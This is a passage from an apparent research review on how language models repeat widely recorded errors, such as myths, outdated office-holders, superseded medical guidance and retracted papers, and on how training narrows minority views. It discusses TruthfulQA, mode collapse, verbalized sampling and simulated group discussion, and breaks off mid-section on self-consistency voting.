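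How often a claim appears in training text could plausibly affect a model's stated confidence indirectly. Tong and colleagues' experiment with invented people showed that frequent claims can shape a model's answer distribution, and the predictions in Yax and colleagues' study often followed how concentrated that distribution was. A widely repeated error could therefore receive high confidence even after training meant to improve calibration. But the link may be much weaker for confidence stated without such training, since token probabilities explained only 10% of its variation in Gemma.

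To test for consensus bias directly, researchers could invent facts, fix the amount of independent evidence for each, and vary only how many copies of that evidence appear in the training text. They would train otherwise identical models on each version, then record the models' answer distributions and stated confidence. Including false claims would show whether the models became equally confident in repeated errors.

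## Which widely recorded claims do models repeat although they are wrong?

The written record can mislead a model for at least four reasons. Writers may share a misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A claim may have been true when it was written, as in articles that call Argentina's footballers the world champions, a title they held from 2022 until the 2026 final. A journal may have retracted a paper that other texts still cite. Or specialists may know that a standard answer is wrong but seldom write that down. If most of the relevant text has the wrong answer, a model that gave each answer exactly as often as the text does would usually be wrong too.

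### Misconceptions and TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the text a model learned from. Their 817 questions, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories, are meant to provoke such answers. They first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more, which they didn't test first. The scores therefore show how models did on suspected weak points, not on typical questions.

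The best result came from GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, no search tool and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "No comment" passed. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

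Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned everything in the text better, including common falsehoods.

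Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't give vague answers, so the small models probably didn't score well only because their answers were vague. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, so it probably wasn't only because the researchers had used the largest GPT-3 to choose the questions, which put that model at a disadvantage. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The evidence for imitation is still indirect, because the researchers didn't count how often each misconception appeared in the training text.

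The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported in January 2025 that the most capable models now often scored highest, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably close to a human score. Even models with only pretraining seemed to improve with size, although it was unclear whether this held when models wrote their own answers. Chat models did much better than pretrained models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training explains part of the improvement. Developers may also have trained models on questions like these. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a high score may be weak evidence of truthfulness in particular.

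In TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version, the right answer was often the odd one out because it appeared with four or five wrong answers, some of which were paraphrases of each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The benchmark's developers replaced the original version with one that has a single wrong answer per question. They argued that models hadn't exploited the flaw, since nearly all of them scored higher on the new version. But guessing scores 50% on the new version and about 20% on the old one, so the higher scores are weak evidence that models hadn't exploited it.

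The new version also contains clues to which answers are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations and hedges. It separated true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. Negation was the most useful clue, partly because "no" is so often right. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. When the researchers removed the pairs with the strongest clues, 14 models kept nearly the same ranking. The clues therefore seem to have little effect on how models rank, though they may still raise scores.

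### Newer tests of false beliefs

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) gave four models 50 statements such as "We only use 10% of our brains" and asked whether each was true. Without search results, GPT-4o accepted 24% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B 22%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 only 8% each. People had accepted 43% of the same myths in one earlier study and 51–63% in another. These models evidently don't just repeat what most people believe. Perhaps their training text contains more articles debunking the myths than endorsing them, but the developers haven't published the data needed to check this.

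The comparison makes the models look better than it should, because the correct answer was always "false" and a model that rejected every statement would have had a perfect score. The list also comes from a book published in 2009, so if psychologists have since revised their view of a statement, an answer that matches the newer view would be marked wrong.

Search results didn't help every model. When Koopman and Zuccon added the top result from a collection of web pages, Llama 4 rejected all the myths, but Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 8% to 10%. They then had each model write a passage supporting each myth and added that passage to the prompt. Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%. A model that accepts few myths under neutral questioning may therefore accept many more when the prompt includes a passage supporting them.

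Outside such tests, people often build a misconception into a question instead of asking whether it is true. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), which uses real health questions with false assumptions, GPT-5 addressed the false assumption in 88% of cases but gave advice that accommodated it in 73%. If both figures cover the same replies, at least 61% of them did both. Such a reply might say that a treatment doesn't work and then explain how to take it. Another language model scored the replies, and a second scoring model gave similar figures.

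### Records that were once right

Suppose a company had the same chief executive for ten years. In a model's training text, 900 texts from that time name her as chief executive, and another 100 name her successor. Every text was true when it was written, but a model that matched these frequencies would give the successor only a 10% probability if asked who the chief executive is, with no date given. If the question included this year's date, the model could use it to favour the successor.

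Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four pretrained models on 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, including heads of government, company chairs and head coaches. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion weights and no search tools. When asked who holds the post, they gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the successor in 53–54% of cases, which is close to the 50% that guessing between the two names would produce.

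In many of these cases the models hadn't learned the successor's name, so the researchers kept only records where a model gave that name a reasonably high probability once the question included a suitable date. In some of these records, the model favoured the successor with a date but the earlier holder without one. The share of such conflicts ranged from 4.1% for the smallest model to 10.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and was highest for heads of state. Starting the prompt with a date produced the successor's name in 61–81% of these conflicts. But the researchers had used dated questions to find the conflicts, so a date would probably help less often elsewhere.

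Hossain and colleagues suggest that models give the older fact because more training text mentions it, but they tested this only indirectly, by comparing models. Other results fit this explanation but don't prove it. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models recalled older facts better than recent ones. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models did best on French quiz questions about history or things that don't change, and worse on questions about the 2000s to the 2020s, though the drop was smaller for some larger models. But the recent questions were also more often about popular culture and news, which are hard for models in general.

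An answer can also show how out of date a model's information is. If a model names PyeongChang as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) dates the answer to between 2018 and 2021. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term stale recall for wrong answers that used to be right, and distinguishes them from confabulation, such as naming someone who never held the post in question.

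Supplying the new fact in the prompt doesn't always work. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models were more likely to choose a memorised answer over a different one in the prompt if the subject was common in the training text. That experiment was narrow, so the paper retests the finding on more models and with more varied prompts.

### Superseded medical guidance

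Outdated answers matter most when people act on them. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines* tested GPT-4 on five fictional hepatitis B patients for whom the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommended different treatments.

*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports a test of GPT-4 run a few days after new guidelines came out, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. Seven doctors rated how well its advice fitted the new guidelines. The rating was 51% when GPT-4 relied on memory and 91% when it had access to the new text. The result shows how much harm outdated training text can do, but not that the model gave too much weight to the majority view.

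*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models and found that all had memorised some outdated medical knowledge. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, a study of neurology questions, one answer from memory relied on a 2010 protocol for determining brain death that no longer matched current guidance. Access to documents didn't always prevent such errors, because systems sometimes combined older or contradictory sources with the correct guideline. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may also support an outdated cancer treatment with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

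Yet models don't always favour the older version. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models about current guidelines, then repeated the questions with the year changed to match an earlier version. Accuracy on the earlier versions was 25–54% of accuracy on the current ones. Some current versions may have more text written about them. The models may also have ignored the year and given the current answer, which would be the opposite mistake to repeating an outdated one.

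### Retracted papers and reversed findings

A retraction notice is usually short, while the paper it withdraws may have attracted years of news coverage and citations. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models, without web search, on the titles and abstracts of 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The papers had attracted a lot of attention online, so there was a good chance that the models' training text mentioned the retractions. GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. All three made this mistake on 125 of the papers.

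The models often explained that nothing in the title or abstract mentioned a retraction, so they may have answered from that text alone and not from what they had learned. Thelwall also asked only about the papers' status, so the test doesn't show how often the models would repeat the findings. A single example in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) shows that this can happen. OLMo 3 7B answered confidently without properly accounting for later corrections.

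*AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) came closer to ordinary use by asking three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. But ChatGPT was also best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have scored low because it failed to find the papers, rather than because it detected the retractions.

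Many discredited findings never get a retraction notice. *Same child, different risk* cites a study by Omiye and colleagues in which four major commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race. To avoid such claims, a model has to give more weight to the later research that refutes them than to the older texts that assume them, without labels that distinguish the two.

### What experts seldom write down

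The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, and called this tacit knowledge. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) gives crocheting and recognising sarcasm as examples of skills that are hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) follows the sociologist Harry Collins in separating knowledge people gain through their bodies from knowledge they gain by taking part in a society. It notes that models have acquired some tacit knowledge, since they couldn't use language without it.

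Experts may also never write down things they could easily explain. Suppose every manual for a pump recommends a monthly oil change, but experienced mechanics change the oil weekly in dusty places and have never had a reason to publish this. A model trained on the manuals would confidently recommend the wrong interval for those places. Documented errors of this kind are hard to find, because a researcher can check the model's answer only after someone has written down what the experts know.

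Training models on what experts do, as well as what they write, could fill some of these gaps. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that models can learn experts' tacit knowledge from their decisions and put it into words. In the pump example, records of oil changes would show the weekly interval even though no manual mentions it. The records could also show a bad habit that the mechanics share, so someone would still have to compare how long the pumps lasted.

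### The same question in another language

A model can use the language of a question as context. If most English texts give one date for a battle and most Turkish texts give another, the model could answer with a different date in each language and sound equally sure of both. A user who asked in only one language would not see the disagreement.

Models answer differently across languages, but often for other reasons. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), Llama 3 70B misunderstood a question in Hindi because it read "Dijon" as "De Janeiro". *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) compared health advice across languages from four models, including ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3. The answers' summaries generally agreed, but other parts differed significantly, and some claims contradicted each other. In *SWORD* (2026),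 which tests whether models reject false versions of facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash performed consistently across languages, whereas Qwen3 models were notably less accurate on the original statements in Asian languages.

Some models change their answers with the language of the question much more than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Llama voted yes on 94% of proposals in Italian but only 54% in French. These are political choices with no correct answer, so the results show how much language can change a model's answers but not which language makes them more accurate.

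None of these results shows that a different majority in the training text caused the difference. A direct test would use an open training collection to find facts on which most texts in one language contradict most texts in another, then ask a model about those facts in both languages. It would also need questions on which most texts in both languages agree, to measure how much worse the model does in one language for other reasons.

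### When a minority deserves more weight

Following expert consensus is usually the best policy for a model. Suppose the consensus is right on 95% of the questions where a few specialists dissent, and the dissenters are right on the other 5%. A model that always followed the consensus would be right on 95% of these questions. If it sided with the dissenters on a random tenth of them, it would be right on only 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05).

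Relying on a model's own judgment of the evidence could be much worse. In a follow-up test, Thelwall asked the same three models whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma 3 reported such errors in 97–100% of the articles in each of eight journals, and GPT OSS reported them in more than 90% of the articles in most of the journals. Thelwall checked a sample of these claims and found that some were wrong and others concerned trivial slips. A model that discounted every finding it could criticise in this way would reject most of the scientific literature, including most of the correct findings.

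A minority deserves more weight when it has evidence that would be unlikely if the majority were right. The rule for updating odds is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the dissenters are right / its probability if they are wrong)

If the majority view has a 95% probability, the odds against the dissenters' view are 19 to 1. A study whose result is ten times as likely if the dissenters are right brings those odds to 1.9 to 1, which gives their view a probability of about 34%. A second, independent study of the same strength would raise it to 84%. A hundred articles about the first study would leave it at 34%, and the number of dissenters doesn't affect the calculation.

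"Stress is the primary cause of ulcers" is one of the 50 myths that Koopman and Zuccon used, but many doctors once believed it. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers. Their view gained ground because antibiotics that killed the bacterium also kept ulcers from returning, which would be surprising if stress were the main cause. At that point, more of the existing texts would still have attributed ulcers to stress than to the bacterium.

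Researchers could test whether models recognise such evidence by training them only on text from before a dispute was settled, asking them which side was right, and comparing their probabilities with the outcome. The test would have to include the many dissenters who turned out to be wrong, since a model that favoured every minority would do well on a list of famous reversals. If a model gave minorities later proved right a higher probability than equally small ones later proved wrong, it would be using something in the text besides the number of people on each side.

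## What happens to minority views?

A minority view can be a factual claim, an interpretation among experts, or a value or preference. The few doctors who blamed a bacterium for ulcers made a factual claim, which the evidence about antibiotics could settle. Experts differ in interpretation when, for example, two groups of historians accept the same documents about the start of a war but weigh them differently. Favoring burial over cremation is a value or preference, and no evidence could show that people who hold it are wrong.

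Suppose that 30% of the relevant people hold each of these views. If a model simulates 1,000 voters, about 300 of them should favour the minority preference, because the user wants to know how many people share it. If the model asserted the factual claim in 30% of its replies and denied it in the rest, it would misinform 30% of its users if the claim is false and 70% if it is true. Its probability for the claim should depend on the evidence instead. Knowing that 30% of historians hold a view gives a reader some idea of how specialists judge the question, but the reader also needs their reasons, and the minority's argument may take as long to explain as the majority's.

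A view's popularity also matters less when the question concerns one person. Someone planning a parent's funeral needs help with their family's wishes, even if most people would choose something else.

### The average answer and the spread of answers

Researchers can measure how closely a model's opinions match a population's by giving the model multiple-choice questions from a survey. They compare the probability the model assigns to each option with the share of people who chose it. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues did this with surveys of Americans, and Durmus and colleagues with surveys from many countries.

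Here is an invented question with five options, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). The figures are percentages.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Model A matches the public's average exactly, yet 80% of the public would choose a different answer. Comparing whole distributions reveals this, but the result depends on the measure. Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance W, which is the smallest total amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move, that turns one distribution into the other. With N options, the similarity is

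1 − W/(N − 1)

This comes to 0.65 for Model A and 0.50 for Model B. Durmus and colleagues instead subtracted the Jensen–Shannon distance from 1. That distance ignores the order of the options, so moving answers from option 1 to option 2 counts as much as moving them from option 1 to option 5. With base-2 logarithms, Model A scores 0.22 and Model B 0.30 on this measure, so Model B now comes out closer to the public than Model A.

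Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions resembled those of some demographic groups much more than others. Durmus and colleagues found that a model's default answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) cites two studies from 2024 in which samples from models could match a group's average but lost much of the variation within the group.

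In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 current models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, usually eight times each. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers people had given in an earlier study. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's.

| Category and answer | Share of people | Share of models' answers |
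|---|---|---|
| Tree: oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit: orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable: tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Country: United States | 66% | 0.2% |

The test is useful because every answer is valid, so a preference for correct answers can't explain the narrowing, although nobody loses representation when a model fails to say "orange". The people were American students around 2004, which explains their choice of country. A broader sample would probably have given more varied answers and widened the gap.

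Overall word frequency doesn't explain the narrowing either. If models chose among the same answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text, their most common answer would have an average share of 12%. Across all 96 categories, it averaged 63%. Models could still be matching how often each word appears in a particular context. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", for instance, but "carrot" may be the more common example of a vegetable.

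### Raters who prefer familiar text

Researchers call a severe loss of variety mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it partly to typicality bias, a tendency of the people who rate responses to prefer familiar text. They model the reward for response y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

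where r_true is how good the response really is, π_ref is the probability the pretrained model gives it, ε is noise, and α is the strength of the bias.

Preference training usually maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pretrained model, so β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Substituting the reward turns this into

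π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good responses, so it cancels out, leaving the pretrained probability raised to a power greater than 1. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If two equally good answers start at 70% and 30%, the second falls to 16% when α equals β, and to 3% when α is three times β. The change is in the weights, so it persists even when a user samples at temperature 1.

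To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal scores for correctness, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, in which case part of α measures a sensible preference. The estimate of 0.57 also used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so 0.57 can't be put into the formula to predict how much variety a model will lose.

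Ratings can't explain all of the loss, because much of it occurs before preference training. The table combines Zhang and colleagues' scores for poem variety with Parikh's figures for one-word answers.

| Stage | Tülu 3 70B: variety of poems | OLMo 3.1 32B: answers that match the most common one across models |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 45.4% | 23% |
| After instruction tuning | 20.8% | 54% |
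| After preference training | 10.8% | 58% |

In both cases, instruction tuning, which uses no ratings, caused the largest change. Some of that change was just the model learning to answer the question at all. When Parikh compared the probabilities of a few common answers directly, the pretrained OLMo model already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories. Instruction tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the answer's average share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58, so it strengthened a preference that pretraining had created.

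Other studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After training, 40–79% of the TruthfulQA questions produced replies that all had the same meaning, which is an improvement on factual questions like these if that meaning is correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied compared with the target text, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. Loss of variety therefore depends on the model and the training data, and developers can reduce it.

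### When raters disagree

Preference training can also shrink a minority preference without typicality bias. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A, 40% prefer B, and the pretrained model finds them equally likely. In the usual model of ratings, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, the solution above multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58, so the probability of A rises to 98% and that of B falls to 2%. Each step follows correctly from the ratings, but nearly all users receive the response that 40% of raters liked less.

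In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs of responses. Raters often disagreed about which response was better. Reward models stand in for human raters during training, but their scores matched people's average ratings less closely where people disagreed or liked the responses about equally.

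Part of that drop occurs because responses with nearly the same average rating leave little variation to predict, which lowers the correlation for any scoring method. But the concern behind the test remains, because a reward model that gives different scores to two equally popular responses will push a language model towards the one it scores higher.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers, so using several chatbots may not expose people to a wider range of views. They sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and converted the replies into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together for texts with similar content. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, replies from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For replies from two different models, the average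 ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave identical mottos when asked to write one for a page about success and wealth.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures lack a fair comparison. Replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.1, but any two sensible replies to the same request will score much higher because they share a topic and a format. The paper instead examines pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on the method used to identify ideas. In the original data, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. This leaves some excess similarity, but less than the original comparison suggested.

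The best-known example, models' metaphors for time, changed too. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 replies from newer models, 80.5% contained a river and 13.6% a weaver. Many rarer comparisons also appeared, and some replies offered several metaphors. The newer models favored one idea, but they also produced alternatives without any special prompt.

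Nobody knows whether people would choose more varied metaphors for time, since the river is one of the oldest. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human replies in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Parikh's test avoids both problems by counting exact words and comparing them with answers people gave before chatbots existed. It found a large difference between models and people. However, the test covers only one-word answers, and a model that always answers "oak" might still describe several sides of a political dispute.

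### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of one joke. A model that has lost variety answers a request for one joke with its most typical joke. They argue that if the model is asked for a distribution instead, its most typical answer should be a varied list that resembles what it learned in pretraining.

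On poems, the trained Tülu model kept 66.8% of the pretrained model's variety with this method, compared with 23.8% when asked for one poem at a time. Across several models and kinds of creative writing, variety rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
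|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent test, measured how much of the range of possible answers to simple questions a model covered. When GPT-4o generated up to 100 answers, the prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*, which also asks for probabilities, covered 77.6%, while a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 89.3% and 92.4%. These results suggest that asking for several answers helps, and that adding probabilities helps only on some tasks.

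More varied wording may also contain few new ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for original or surprising metaphors, the replies varied more and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.34 to about 4, which was not statistically significant. Parikh found a similar limit when asking 44 models for an unusual fruit. They named 12 different fruits instead of the usual 4, but 44% of the answers were durian.

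Restoring variety to a model's answers does not necessarily make them representative of a population. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed American states with probabilities, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. If a model did the same for political opinions, its probabilities would reflect how often each opinion appears in written text, which can differ from the share of the public that holds it.

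Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' behaviour with people's. In simulations based on real conversations, one model tried to persuade another to donate to a charity. Asking the model playing the potential donor for several possible replies at each turn brought the distribution of donations closer to the real one. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on the human conversations. This is better evidence that the method helps models simulate people than a wider range of poems is, though it covers only one situation.

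### Opinions that summaries leave out

When governments and other organisations use a language model to summarise thousands of public comments, minority views are already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on ten questions, with 300 written opinions per question from people in the United States. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

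To find minority opinions, the researchers looked for texts whose embeddings were far from those of similar texts. The summaries represented these opinions less well than the others, with an average gap of 0.0364, compared with 0.0011 for random groups of the same size. The gap appeared with every model, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040.

The ratio makes the effect look larger than it is. A random group should have a gap of about zero, so even a small consistent effect would be many times larger. One point on a five-point rating corresponds to 0.125 on the scoring scale, so 0.0364 is about 0.3 of a point. The scoring model's output also has a correlation of only about 0.5 with individual people's ratings of how well a summary represented them. If the model gives lower scores to unusual text regardless of the summary, this would inflate the gap, and comparison with random groups wouldn't reveal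 it.

The method also finds unusual reasons more often than unpopular positions. On whether tariffs would help or harm the country, for instance, the researchers searched separately among people who expected good effects, people who expected harm, and people who were neutral. One opinion they found was that tariffs help restart conversations about race. On a question about how AI had changed people's lives, one person described using it to ferment kombucha. A fair summary of 300 comments could omit the one about kombucha, so a gap of zero isn't necessarily the right target.

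In a second test, 1,000 people per question said whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. The summaries represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. This group overlapped by less than 10% with the people the automatic method had found. Some of their opinions were ordinary, such as uncertainty about what tariffs would do. A summary could therefore cover every unusual argument and still leave out many people who consider themselves a minority.

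### Simulated groups that agree too often

Researchers also use groups of models to simulate human discussions. Shao tested how well this works with the Wason task, a logic puzzle. In the standard version, people see four cards showing a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the vowel and the odd number, but most people choose wrongly.

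The study used records of 100 human groups that had discussed a puzzle. For each participant, it created one agent, a copy of a DeepSeek model that started with the answer that person gave before the discussion. The agents then discussed the puzzle with each other. Without these starting answers, the model could have solved the puzzle on its own, and its success would have revealed little about discussion.

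The human rate of full agreement ranges from 24% to 57%, depending on how researchers count people who never spoke. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. Of these human groups, 51.1% reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups in the model's ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the planned comparison of all 100 groups showed larger gaps in the same direction.

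Groups could agree fully and still be wrong. When the puzzle used words such as "maple" and "lantern" instead of letters and numbers, 98.7% of the reasoning groups still agreed fully, but the share that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12% to 74%.

Agents seem to agree for different reasons in chat mode and reasoning mode. When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on the discussion. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, so the agents mostly reached the same answer without reading each other's arguments, presumably because they were copies of one model. In chat mode, 34.6% of final answers matched the agents' initial answers, compared with 17.1% in reasoning mode.

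A Qwen model also agreed more often than people did. But the study covers only one puzzle, which has a correct answer, and Shao reports too little agreement on a subjective task. The results therefore give researchers a reason to distrust simulated consensus, but not a way to correct for it in other discussions.

### Does narrow output return as training text?

Models may narrow later text in two ways: by influencing what people write and by supplying text for other models to train on. There is evidence for the first. Parikh and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* both cite experiments by Doshi and Hauser, in which stories written with AI help got better ratings but were more alike. In another experiment, essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, had less varied content.

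If 10% of the human texts express one view and 90% express a single rival, the minority view makes up only 1.2% of a model's output at a temperature of 0.5. If the next model trained only on that output and was sampled in the same way, the view's share of output would fall to 0.015%. But if each later model trained on half original human text and half output from the previous model, the minority view would make up 5.6% of the second model's training text and 5.2% of the third's, and would then stay at just over 5%.

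Chance can remove a rare view even without a low temperature. If 1% of a model's texts express a view, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a model trained only on that sample couldn't learn it. The research Parikh cites likewise found that repeated training on generated text destroyed the rarest material first. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding generated text to the human text, rather than replacing the human text, avoided this collapse.

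Developers train models on generated text. DeepSeek trained one version of its V3 chat model on the output of another of its models. Parikh found a preference in OLMo that may have come from generated training data. When asked to pick any word, the pretrained model never gave "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After instruction tuning, it gave that word in 14% of valid answers, and later training reduced the share to 2%. In the part of the tuning data that shows models how to use software tools, "serendipity" was the word that an artificial random-word tool returned most often. The link to the tool data is only a correlation, but the results show that one stage of training can introduce a narrow preference and another can weaken it.

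Parikh compared models of similar size and found no overall trend in variety across releases. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, but several recent Claude models became less so. Other models gave Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers about half as often as they gave Claude Opus 4.5's.

Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying minority views by measuring the range of factual claims that 27 models made about topics from different countries. Newer models tended to make more varied claims, and giving models search results increased the variety, though by different amounts for different countries. An ordinary web search still produced more variety than the models did. Search results can therefore add claims that a model would otherwise leave out, as long as people keep publishing those claims and the results don't all repeat the majority view.

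### Minority positions on request

A model that rarely states a view may still produce it when asked. Durmus and colleagues found that asking a model to answer from the perspective of a given country moved its answers closer to opinions there, although some of the answers reflected stereotypes. Models can also argue for claims they reject, as Llama 4 did when it wrote passages supporting the myths in Koopman and Zuccon's study.

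Such passages show that a model can argue for a position, but not that it describes the position as its supporters would. If the position is a value, the people who hold it can judge whether the description is fair. If it is an interpretation that experts dispute, a good description also includes the documents or results the dissenters rely on. If it is a factual claim, the description has to state how strong the evidence is, since a persuasive case for a myth could mislead the reader.

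The user also has to think to ask for minority views. A patient in the 1980s who had heard of the bacterial theory of ulcers could have asked about it by name. A patient who had heard only about stress could still have asked what other explanations doctors had proposed and what evidence supported each, but few people would think to ask that after a confident answer that mentioned only stress.

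## Does asking many times, or asking many models, correct the error?

Someone who doubts a model's answer can ask again, or ask other models, and see which answer is most common. This corrects mistakes that arise by chance in sampling, because they tend to differ between replies. It can't correct a mistake that a model makes in most of its replies, or that most models share.

### Voting over many solutions

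In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed a voting method, self-consistency, for problems that need several steps of reasoning. The model writes many solutions at a moderate temperature, and a program returns the most common final answer. They expected it to work because different valid lines of reasoning often lead to the correct answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree on an answer.

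The vote estimates the total probability of each final answer:

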